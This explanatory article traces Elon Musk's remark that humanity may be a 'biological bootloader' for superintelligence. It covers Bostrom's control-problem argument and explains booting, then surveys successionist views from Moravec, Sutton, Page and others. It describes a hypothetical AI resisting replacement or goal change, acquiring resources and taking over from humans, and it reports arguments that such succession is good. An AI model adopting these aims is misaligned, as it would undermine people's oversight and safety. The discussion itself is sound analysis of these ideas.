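# Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence

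## What did Musk say in 2014, and what is a bootloader?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the operating system and hands control to it. The operating system in his comparison is digital superintelligence, software that far exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task. Musk first made the remark in August 2014, as a fear, and has repeated it many times since, sometimes in a different tone. It has become a reference point in the debate on AI succession, a future in which AI takes over from humans as the leading form of intelligence.

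On Sunday, 3 August 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter (now X), "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and then, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable." Roughly a million people followed his account at the time, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*. The Verge's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'* (2014) reproduced two more of his posts from that day. In one, he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and wrote: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, he recommended *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book on AI and the end of the human era.

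Musk had been publicly expressing concern about AI for some months. In June he had told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field and not to earn a return. IBTimes, in *Elon Musk*, quoted his reason: "I think there is potentially a dangerous outcome there."

### The book behind the post

Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. His book was a month old. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists its publication date as 3 July, and Newcomb's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), an ABC News article, reported that it would not reach the United States until September. Musk probably knew the argument already, since Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgments, among many people whose discussions had helped clarify his thinking.

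Bostrom's argument begins with a comparison to gorillas. Humans are not especially strong, but a modest advantage in general intelligence made them dominant on the planet, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If a machine had a comparable advantage over humans, their fate would likewise depend more on the machine. Humans do have the advantage of building the machine, and in principle they could build one that protects human values. Bostrom calls the difficulty of doing so the control problem. He also thinks there will be only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

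The gap could open quickly. Bostrom describes a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. Each version designs a smarter one, and under some conditions this loop leads to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician Irving John Good had the idea in 1965. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage in which he called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

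*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, sets out the two main claims in Bostrom's case for expecting a superintelligence not to be docile. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as intelligent as Einstein's could, without contradiction, live to count blades of grass. The second is that almost any final goal gives its owner a reason to preserve itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources. Unless its makers chose its goals with great care, then, a superintelligence could have reasons to push humans aside without bearing them any ill will.

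Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers any intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains, whether or not they run on computers. He also considers enhanced brains and networks of people, but expects machines to far surpass them, partly because people can easily copy and edit software and expand its memory. Musk's word "digital" limits the term to the machine kind, which would include a scanned human brain running as software. Bostrom estimates that such a mind, running at ten thousand times normal speed, could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

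Bostrom says in his preface that he is not claiming any of this was close, and the book calls a breakthrough only "somewhat likely" this century. Musk added "increasingly probable" himself and gave no reasons for it in the post. Not everyone accepted the premises, either. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thought intelligence was made of too many separate skills for one project to get far ahead of the world, which would mean that no single machine would take over quickly. Brundage also cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that complexity might limit how far machines could advance, in which case there might be nothing so far above humans to hand over to.

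### How the press read it

Reporters picked up the posts within a day or two. Their headlines focused on the nuclear comparison, and the bootloader remark, which needed explaining, got less attention. The Independent, in *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*, defined a bootloader as "the preliminary bit of software that loads an operating system". It called Musk's outlook gloomy and thanked him with a joke about having already seen *The Matrix*. The Verge's writer took the post to mean that humans are "merely the fleshy precursors to robot dominance", and contrasted this with the view of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines and so never fall behind them.

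ExtremeTech's *Elon Musk warns us that human-level AI is 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'* (2014) gives the darkest reading. Its writer took the post to mean that once the AI is running, humans will be superfluous and "quickly erased". He did not believe this would happen, because humans badly want to survive and have lived with nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. That history is less reassuring about AI, because Bostrom is worried about something that has plans of its own, which nuclear weapons do not.

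IBTimes described Bostrom's book as involving "a robot uprising", but the machines in it could be dangerous without grievance or revolt. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) was more accurate. It left out the term "bootloader" but explained how harmless-looking goals go wrong, using Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi, then that of an AI that protects human life by locking everyone in climate-controlled rooms.

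The short post *Superintelligence* on the blog kottke.org presented Musk's sentence as a "succinct summary of Bostrom's argument". The sentence fairly summarizes half of that argument, that humans may come before something much greater and then cease to matter. It leaves out how people might choose what they build, which Bostrom spent much of his book discussing.

### What happens when a computer starts

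When a computer is off, its operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is stored on the disk. The processor runs programs from working memory, so another program, the bootloader, must first copy the operating system there. The operating system cannot do this itself because it is not running yet. The older name, "bootstrap loader", refers to the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

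*Booting and Boot Managers*, a chapter of a manual for SUSE Linux, describes how a classic PC gets round this. The machine first runs the BIOS, which is firmware, or software that the manufacturer builds in. The BIOS sets up the screen and keyboard, tests the memory and finds the first hard disk. Then it copies the first 512 bytes of that disk, the master boot record, into memory and runs the code at the beginning. Of those 512 bytes, 64 hold a table of how the disk is divided into sections, and the last two hold a fixed number that marks the record as valid. That leaves 446 bytes for the first stage of the bootloader, about as many characters as fit in six lines of print.

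That is too little room to do much. GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux machines, is maintained by the free-software project GNU. GNU describes the "sole function" of GRUB's first stage as reading the next piece of GRUB from the disk and jumping to it. The first stage cannot find a file by name, so the installation program writes the location of the next piece into it beforehand. The next piece fetches the rest of GRUB, which is large enough to read files and show the user a menu of operating systems.

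GRUB then loads the kernel, the core of the chosen operating system, and transfers control to it. These two jobs are the purpose of a bootloader (GNU, 2023). The kernel starts everything else. This is the second handover of the boot process. In the first, the BIOS "yields control" to the bootloader, as Red Hat puts it in *A Detailed Look at the Boot Process*.

A Linux kernel of ten megabytes, which is not unusual, is more than 20,000 times as large as those 446 bytes, and a full operating system takes up gigabytes. The 446-byte limit applies to the older design. Newer PCs have firmware that can load a bigger bootloader from an ordinary file, but the order of events is much the same.

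### Where the comparison fits and where it does not

Most of this applies to humans in Musk's sentence. They come first, they are necessary because somebody has to make the chips and write the first programs, and they give up control at the end. They would also be tiny next to what they start, which closely matches Bostrom's view. In Brundage's paraphrase, Bostrom regards humans as the dumbest animals capable of building a global community, not as the pinnacle of evolution.

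The metaphor also suggests importance that is easy to overlook. Nothing runs without a bootloader, but hardly anyone thinks about it once the computer has started. Gordon Matzigkeit, who helped bring the GRUB bootloader into the GNU project, jokes in its manual that the bootloader is "the most important software of all" and that nobody ever understood what he was talking about.

The comparison is imperfect because a bootloader copies a finished kernel from disk into memory, whereas humans would have to create the superintelligence. People also write bootloaders deliberately and know what they will load. GRUB's developers built it to recognise particular kernel formats, and its menu comes from a file that someone prepares in advance. Nobody designed humans to start a superintelligence, and humans would not necessarily know what they were starting, since Bostrom expects most AIs to be "extremely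 alien", with goals that could diverge radically from human ones. The nearest thing to a bootloader in Bostrom's book is the seed AI, which starts small and leads to something far larger. Bostrom writes that a mature seed AI would devise new algorithms "to bootstrap its cognitive performance".

Once the kernel is running, the copy of the bootloader in memory is no longer needed, but the original stays on the disk and runs again at every restart. If it is erased, the computer will not start the next time. GRUB even includes a rescue mode, from which a user can sometimes recover a machine when other parts fail to load. The "quickly erased" in ExtremeTech's reading therefore comes from Bostrom's argument about goals and resources, or from films, rather than from the metaphor. Musk's later idea that biological intelligence should remain as a backstop in case digital intelligence proves fragile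 fits a program that stays on the disk. The metaphor does imply loss of control, because the bootloader has no part in what the operating system does while it runs.

Three words in Musk's 2014 remark convey his attitude. "Hope" and "unfortunately" both show that he did not want this outcome. "Just" is more ambiguous. With it, Musk allows that humans might start a superintelligence but objects to their being nothing more than that, which leaves open whether he feared extinction or only irrelevance. Without these three words, the remark would be a neutral description, and his April 2025 restatement, which Arena also quotes, uses none of them.

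In 2014, though, Musk almost certainly meant the remark as a warning. He compared AI with nuclear weapons on the same day. That October, he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat facing humanity. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon.

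## When has Musk repeated the remark, and how has its tone changed?

After 2014, Musk repeated the bootloader comparison in two long public conversations and two short posts on X. An interviewer raised it with him again in December 2026.

| Date | Setting | What was said |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2018 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI" |
| 29 August 2019 | Debate with Jack Ma in Shanghai | Musk repeats the comparison and hopes future AIs will be "nice" |
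| 2 April 2025 | Post on X | "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader" |
| 4–5 October 2026 | Post on X | Spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" |
| 1 December 2026 | Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded* | The host asks whether this role is a tragedy or a law of nature |

Musk first made the remark in a post in August 2014. Some outlets date it to 2019, probably because the Shanghai debate that year had such a large audience, but Musk had already told Rogan in 2018 that he had made the comment "some years ago".

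### Joe Rogan's podcast, September 2018

Rogan hosts a popular American podcast of long, loosely structured interviews. Musk's episode aired live late on Thursday, 6 September, according to Fortune (2018). The Singju Post, a site that publishes transcripts, gives the date as 7 September, perhaps because it was already past midnight on the East Coast. Most headlines afterwards were about Musk smoking a joint on camera.

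Before Musk mentioned the bootloader, Rogan asked whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk said yes, but less than it used to be, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". When Rogan suggested that he worried less because he had lost some of his hope, Musk replied, "Pretty much." He said AI was "not necessarily bad" but was "definitely going to be outside of human control". In the nearer term, he expected the main danger to come from people using AI as a weapon against each other.

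A little later, Rogan suggested that materialism drives innovation, because people always want the newest phone or laptop and spend money to get it. He said humans might build technology by instinct, as ants build an anthill. Musk agreed, and this reminded him of his old comment that "it feels like we are the biological bootloader for AI".

Rogan's prompt gave the metaphor a different emphasis from the one it had in 2014, when Musk was recommending a book about how AI developers might avoid a disaster and telling people to be "super careful". With Rogan, he was agreeing that nobody in particular decides to build superintelligence. He had just described Google and its users as one "giant cybernetic collective", in which everyone who types in a question helps to program the AI. In that picture, the bootloader is all of humanity going about its business, so there is no obvious person to ask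 to be more careful.

Musk then said that the non-human share of intelligence was growing, and that humans would eventually account for very little of it. But he also thought AI would resemble people in one way, calling it in large part "our id writ large". The id is Sigmund Freud's name for the unconscious part of the mind that holds basic drives. Musk connected it with the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion. He said the things people like, hate and fear are all on the internet, as a projection of that system.

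This fits the metaphor poorly, since a bootloader leaves none of its own character in the operating system it starts. It also differs from the view of Bostrom, who expected most AIs to be "extremely alien". If Musk was right, human character would affect humanity's successor, even if people had no control over it once it was running. He did not draw that conclusion on the podcast, and it offers little comfort, since hate and fear are among the things passed on.

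Rogan later asked Musk what had made him a fatalist. Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and "this was futile". He thought ordinary regulation would fail because it begins only after a new technology has hurt or killed people. An outcry follows, then an investigation, then rulemaking, and years pass before anyone enforces a rule. He said the car industry had successfully fought seat belt requirements for more than a decade, although the figures showed very clearly that belts saved lives. With AI, he argued, ten years from the point at which it becomes dangerous would be too long.

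Musk was calmer in 2018 because he had failed, and he did not say that AI looked any safer. Rogan called the situation a doomsday countdown, but Musk preferred the word "singularity" and compared it with a black hole, where nobody can see what happens past the event horizon. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he said. He was certain only that humans would not control it.

He had not quite given up, either. He thought merging human minds with AI was probably the best outcome for people, and he was funding the company Neuralink to make it possible. Someone wholly resigned to being a bootloader would have less reason to do that. He seems to have been fatalistic about controlling AI but to have considered the fate of humans without that control still undecided.

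### The debate with Jack Ma, August 2019

Musk repeated the comparison the following summer at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He was debating Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who saw more promise than danger in AI. Boyle began *Billionaires Jack Ma and Elon Musk debate AI* by asking whose side Musk was on, which suggests that his position was already hard to place.

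Ma objected that people are smarter than the computers they invent. Musk thought people who reason this way overrate themselves. He said the biggest mistake he saw AI researchers make was "assuming that they're intelligent". He said they are not intelligent compared with AI, and that many of them "cannot imagine something smarter than themselves".

Ma's argument is weak as a claim about ability. By 2019, the programmers of chess engines had been losing to their own programs for decades, so inventing a machine does not guarantee staying ahead of it. Boyle notes that researchers at the time replied that chess and Go are specialised tasks and that general intelligence was still far off. That reply is about timing, but Ma was arguing about what is possible at all.

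Ma's argument is stronger if it is about who is in charge. A computer has a bootloader, but it also has an owner, who chose the operating system and can replace it. Ma in effect cast people as the owner, while Musk cast them as the bootloader. Musk's remarks about the intelligence of researchers don't settle which of them is right. They offer a reason clever people might fail to see a superintelligence coming, but he could give sceptics the same reply if none were coming.

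Musk expected future AIs to be far more intelligent than people and, Boyle reports, admitted he was not sure what to do about it. "I hope they're nice," he said.

In 2014 Musk hoped humans would be more than a bootloader, but by 2019 he was hoping that whatever they start would treat them well. This is consistent with what he had told Rogan, since a person who expects to lose control can still care a great deal about what happens next. It also has little substance for an answer from someone who had been warning about the problem for five years.

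### The post of April 2025

The next dated use is from 2 April 2025, when Musk posted that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. This version expresses the least feeling. It makes essentially the same claim as the second sentence of his 2014 remark, which called the outcome "increasingly probable", but it omits the words that conveyed regret in 2014, "hope", "unfortunately" and "just".

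Musk had also founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok, so by 2025 he was helping to build what he was describing. The post's flat tone might mean that he had accepted the prospect, that he was reluctant to call the long-term consequences of a product he was selling unfortunate, or that he saw no need to repeat a regret he had expressed many times. Nothing in the post shows which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to treat the missing regret as approval.

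Musk's wording was more confident by 2025. In 2014 he spoke of a probability, but in the later version he described what the evidence seemed to show. He gave no evidence either time.

### The post of October 2026

Musk first expressed approval of the idea in his post of 4–5 October 2026, where he wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had "recast" his long-standing warning but was still concerned about AI safety.

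"Success condition" is an engineer's phrase for the test that a program or mission must pass to count as having worked. An ordinary bootloader passes if the operating system is running and has control, regardless of what happens to the bootloader afterwards. Musk applies the same kind of test to humanity, based on what it starts, but he also requires the superintelligence to leave Earth and spread.

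That is why the post reads so differently from the one in 2014, even though both describe humans handing over to something greater. Musk presented the handover as bad news in 2014, but here he includes it in the definition of success. He had called the prospect "great" before, to Rogan, but only alongside "terrible".

The wording is open to interpretation. "A" success condition allows for others, and one of them might be that humans are around to see it. Musk could also use the phrase without liking the role, since a person can think that being a bootloader is a poor fate and still think that starting something that reaches the stars is the best outcome a bootloader can have. The phrase could also be partly a joke, as it applies the language of a launch checklist to the fate of the species. Musk runs a rocket company, so he has an obvious interest in a version of success that requires rockets.

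IBTimes UK's "recast" is therefore a fair description of Musk's words, but it would be too strong if taken to mean a settled change of mind.

### The Tablet interview, December 2026

Two months later Musk was the first guest on *God Coded*, a podcast from the American Jewish magazine Tablet. Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?* gives the release date as 1 December and the host as Liel Leibovitz. The bootloader exchange appears in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an abridged translation on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

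Leibovitz brought up the metaphor, describing it as Musk's cold idea that humans may be only the tiny piece of code that starts a digital superintelligence. He asked whether, if so, this was a tragedy or a law of nature. In the translation, Musk does not use the word "bootloader" in his answer or disown it, and he does not choose either option. He predicts that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but does not think humans should leave the stage because of it. He is unsure how robust digital intelligence will prove and wants people to remain as a backstop. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* likewise reports that he defended preserving humanity as a possible safeguard.

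He also said he would most like a future like the one in the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, where vastly superior AIs run a civilisation that spans much of the galaxy and people live long, free and comfortable lives. Musk describes these AIs as friendly guardians who actively help humans to flourish. This future still involves a kind of handover, since the humans in the novels control little. But their role is very different from that of a bootloader, which nobody needs once the computer is on. The example also makes somewhat more specific the hope he expressed in Shanghai that the machines would be nice.

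Leibovitz then asked what humans would have left to live for if machines had solved every problem of survival. Musk replied that people would find the answer when they reached that point, and that if something eliminated them first, they would never have the chance to look. This is a modest argument for human survival, but in it Musk values people for something other than the machines they start.

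Musk expressed similar views elsewhere in the interview. He said that everything his companies do is meant to maximise the future "light cone" of human consciousness, the region of space and time that it could ever reach. In October he had said that superintelligence was going to the stars. The two aims are compatible if humans travel with the machines, but not if only the machines go. Musk also rejected the view that the Earth would be better off with nobody on it, and suggested that people who hold it start with themselves.

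Elsewhere in the conversation, Musk made humans sound very small. He said that once superintelligence exists, wars and alliances between nations will look to it much as the quarrels of chimpanzee tribes look to people, who watch and take notes. He had told Rogan in 2018 that humans were "one notch above a chimp". Yet when the conversation turned to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, he said that "to Optimus, we are the gods". That comparison gives humans a much higher status than the bootloader remark does, though both put humans at the beginning of something.

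### From regret to approval?

Musk's remarks seem to move from regret in 2014 to resignation in 2018 and qualified approval in October 2026, but the December interview does not fit that progression. If the October post reflected a change of mind, he had taken back much of it within two months.

Musk's tone has changed more in his posts than in his conversations. He regretted the prospect in the first post, merely reported it in the 2025 post, and found something great in it in the October 2026 post. In conversation, he told Rogan that nobody would control AI and that it might be terrible or great. In Shanghai he hoped that it would be nice. On *God Coded* he expected it to dwarf humanity and hoped that it would look after people. The conversations alone give little reason to think that he has changed his mind since 2018.

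Musk's conversations are better evidence of what he thinks than his posts, because each post shows only one side of a view that nearly always has two when he speaks at length. Three posts in twelve years are also very few for someone who posts as often as Musk, and a bad mood or a good joke could account for any one of them. The conversations are imperfect evidence too, because Rogan invited a fatalistic answer by bringing up ants, and Leibovitz let him choose only between seeing the role, if humans do have it, as a tragedy or as a law of nature.

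Musk has grown steadily more confident that the metaphor is true. In 2014 he called it "increasingly probable" that humans are a bootloader, in 2018 he said it felt true, and in 2025 he said it "increasingly" appeared true. By October 2026 he was taking it as given and discussing what would count as being a good bootloader. His growing certainty about this outcome can sound like growing fondness for it, particularly when the remark is only one sentence long.

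The October post would be real approval if Musk thought a superintelligence spreading through the galaxy was a success even with no humans left. The post's wording doesn't rule that out, but his answer to Leibovitz counts against it, because there he wanted humans to stay.

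## Does the remark mean that AI should replace humans?

Taken literally, it does not. Calling humanity a bootloader means that humans come first, start something greater and hand over control. Whether they should do so is a separate question. But people often hear more in the phrase, because it can carry five different claims:

- Humans will build minds greater than their own.
- Those minds will hold most of the world's intelligence.
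- Humans will lose control of the future, or disappear.
- Producing such minds is what humans are for.
- This would be good.

Each step down this list needs a premise that the claim above it does not provide. Musk has plainly predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence, that most intelligence will be digital, and that humans will lose control. He has not said that producing superintelligence is humanity's purpose, and he calls the prospect good only with qualifications.

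### Share, control and purpose

A single superintelligent machine could outthink anyone alive and still do only a small part of the world's thinking, so machines would hold most of the world's intelligence only if a great many were built. Musk expects this, and he sometimes measures intelligence by the electricity it runs on. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026, he asked how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so all the brains on Earth use roughly 160 gigawatts. Patel put the world's computing capacity at perhaps 20 to 25 gigawatts. By this measure humans are still well ahead, and their share would not fall below 1% until machines drew about 16 terawatts, some thirty times the average electricity use of the United States. A watt may not produce the same amount of thought in a chip as in a brain, so this is only a rough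 estimate of how much would have to be built.

Musk predicted at the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles on 6 May 2024 that more than 99% of intelligence would eventually be digital, according to Axios' *Musk* (2024). Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes him as saying, "Eventually, the percent of intelligence that is biological will be less than 1%."

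The biological share of intelligence can shrink without humans losing any intelligence. Suppose digital intelligence starts out equal to biological intelligence and doubles every year, while biological intelligence stays constant. After n years, the biological share is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). It is a third after one year, a ninth after three, and 1/129, or about 0.8%, after seven. Similarly, England's share of the world's English speakers has shrunk for centuries, though people in England still speak English. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. If he is right and the yearly doubling starts then, the biological share will fall below 1% in about 2038.

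Musk told Patel it was "difficult to imagine" that humans would be in charge of AI if they had 1% of its intelligence. He usually supports this by pointing out that chimpanzees are not in charge of humans. But that comparison, like Bostrom's with gorillas, depends on the gap in ability between individual minds, not on each group's share of total intelligence. A vast number of obedient machines, none cleverer than a person, could have nearly all the world's intelligence while people stayed in charge. Humans could also lose control without dying out, as chimpanzees control very little and still exist. Musk predicts the loss of control but treats extinction as a risk. In December 2026 he said the chance that superintelligence would destroy all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

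Neither outcome would show what humans are for. The end of the dinosaurs made room for large mammals, but producing mammals was not the purpose of dinosaurs. In *Understanding Media* (1964), the media theorist Marshall McLuhan made a comparison close to Musk's, saying that people help machines reproduce as bees help plants. But bees visit flowers for food and pollinate them by accident. A real bootloader has a purpose because programmers gave it one, so the claim that humans have a similar purpose needs either a designer or a theory of how a species can have a purpose without one. Musk proposes a different purpose in the *God Coded* interview, where, as 虎嗅网 translates it, he says the meaning of life is to expand consciousness, go into space and understand as much of the universe as possible. Superintelligence might help with that, and so might a larger human population.

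Even a genuine purpose can be a bad one, as when a land mine fulfils its purpose by maiming someone. Musk came closest to calling succession good on Patel's podcast, when he said it was a good thing if intelligence continued into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence and consciousness. Patel asked whether the mission of SpaceX was then for AIs on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans. "Yeah," Musk replied, and added, "To be fair, I'm very pro-human." He wanted humans to be "along for the ride". But "ideally" makes human survival a preference rather than a condition, so on that wording a future with only machines would still be a success, though a disappointing one. One adverb in an unscripted conversation is weak evidence of his view, though Musk did have the chance to correct Patel's summary and did not.

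### Who would welcome succession?

Successionists go further than this. They think AI succession would be good or at least acceptable under stated conditions. A Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls this "a niche position in the AI world", but some influential people hold it.

The classic statement of this view is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would carry on its culture without its slow biology. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away, like aged parents. Moravec thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about their makers, and he expected that some people might move their own minds into computers. His metaphor is kinder than Musk's, because children take after their parents, whereas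 an operating system inherits nothing from its bootloader. But it also assumes a lot, since children share their parents' basic feelings because they share their biology, which machines would lack.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, has a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. He set it out in an interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
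2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's successors could be machines or augmented humans. His final step connects intelligence with power, a premise that Musk's 1% forecast lacks, but Sutton asserts it without much defence. The whole argument concerns only what will happen. Sutton acknowledges this by saying that good and bad outcomes are both still possible.

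He also has other reasons for welcoming succession. He thinks building a mind would complete a very old human effort to understand what minds are, and would begin one of the great stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds would understand themselves and could therefore change themselves deliberately. He says it is "our choice" whether to think of them as offspring or as strangers. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton argues more briefly that AI can be viewed as the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability alone is not a reason to embrace something, since death is also inevitable and few people embrace it.

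Patel accepted the four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that Nazis were human and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a generation of them, so kinship with the successors would be little reason for comfort. Sutton answered that most people already have almost no influence over the world, that humanity's record is poor, and that nobody is entitled to a good future just for having been here first. The point about influence is weaker than it looks, because someone with one vote among millions still loses something when elections stop.

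Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, would hand over only to a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. A machine that spread across the galaxy without feeling anything would not qualify. Faggella therefore wants countries to coordinate, so that a race between companies does not decide what takes over. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, and it would be too late to correct a mistake after a handover.

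Others think humanity should not be replaced, however impressive its successor. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave perhaps the best defence of this view in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), which is not about AI. He imagined well-meaning and far more capable aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought that a person who resists them need not first prove that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view, and that the only question left is which side one is on. This directly conflicts with Sutton's request that people take "the point of view of the universe". Williams's argument permits loyalty to humanity, but it does not show that a conscious machine's life would be worth less than a person's.

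### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk had this argument in person with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) has the best record of Page's side. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was a guest at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Musk and Page argued about AI there into the early hours, in front of a growing circle of guests.

Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form, and he worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who treats life forms as inferior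 merely because they are made of silicon. The term, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from the debate on animal rights, where it describes people who favour their own species merely because it is theirs. Eleven years later, Musk's post about carrying superintelligence to the stars resembled Page's argument that digital life should spread through the galaxy.

Readly's *The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, has a similar exchange. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light, and Page asks why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable. When Page accuses him of bias, Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Isaacson places this in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. One of the dates may be wrong, or the two men may have had the same argument more than once. Musk says they discussed AI dozens or hundreds of times, often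 while he was staying at Page's house.

Page's question assumes that the machine is conscious. If it isn't, his galaxy could be full of activity with nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children. Tegmark reports that at dinner that evening Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring, while Faggella considers it nearly the whole issue.

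Musk himself gave a harsher version under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding nonprofit mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to the insult. In the *God Coded* interview, he called it the last straw. He said he had asked Page which team he was on, almost exactly Williams's question, and had then decided to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

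Tegmark independently confirms the argument and the insult. Only Musk reports the remark that human extinction would be fine, and it does not quite match the account in *Life 3.0*, where Page expected things to go well. The claim that the insult led to OpenAI also depends on Musk's account of his own motives, which he gave in a court case where a story about protecting humanity helped him. The insult is at best part of the explanation. Before the Napa party, Musk had told his biographer Ashlee Vance that he feared Page might be building robots capable of destroying mankind. He also testified, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, which was reason enough to want a rival. Fortune (2023) attributes the end of Musk and Page's friendship mainly to Musk's recruitment of the Google scientist Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI.

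### The futures Musk says he wants

Musk's first hope is that people will merge with AI. In a 2018 interview with "Axios on HBO", he called AI an "existential threat" and said people could overcome it only by joining with machines. He expected Neuralink to make this possible in about a decade, with a chip and tiny wires in the skull. He also wanted to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising purely digital intelligence. By 2024 he was describing the problem as one of speed. Averaged over a day, people put out less than one bit of information per second, so for a fast AI, dealing with a human would be "like talking to a tree", according to Muskwiki's summary of his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

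A faster connection would let people tell an AI more, but Musk forecasts that biological intelligence will be under 1% of the total. If he is right and everyone merges, the brain will do less than 1% of the thinking in the average merged mind. The brain might still set the goals. If it did not, merger would be a gentler form of succession, and Sutton includes augmented humans among the possible successors.

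Musk's second idea is to keep biological intelligence as a backup. At the Milken conference he said he did not want AI that was "brittle", and pointed out that circuit boards do badly "out in the elements". Humans can live on plants and reproduce without a chip factory, so they might survive a disaster that stopped every computer. 凤凰网 reports that in December 2026 he refused to reduce humanity to a bootloader, and that his reason was engineering reliability, not sentiment. But this reason holds only while machines are fragile, and a superintelligence could presumably design circuit boards that survive outdoors.

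His third hope is for friendly guardians like the AIs in Banks's Culture novels, which he told Patel were the closest thing to a non-dystopian future. To give AI a reason to look after people, Musk proposes building it to seek the truth and be curious about the universe. Such an AI would find humans more interesting than rocks, he argued, and would gain very few extra robots by eliminating them. Patel objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did excellent physics without becoming people anyone would want in power, and that an AI could turn the matter in human bodies into something even more interesting. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities. Curiosity is also a poor guarantee of kindness, since curious scientists harm mice in experiments.

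### Are these hopes consistent with losing control?

In 2026 Musk repeatedly said that humans would probably not stay in charge. He told Patel it would be "foolish" to assume they could control machines a million times more intelligent. In July he told The Economist it was "unlikely" that humans would be in control in ten years, though the magazine stated this as a certainty in the headline of *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In a podcast with Isaacson that October, which 虎嗅网 translated, he said that people would no longer be able to give such machines orders.

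The Culture fits these statements well, because its humans live happily without being in charge. Musk wants to replace control with good values. At the trial he compared AI to a very smart child, whom parents cannot control once it has grown up but can teach to be honest and good. This view is consistent, but it depends heavily on the upbringing. When Patel made a similar comparison, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach.

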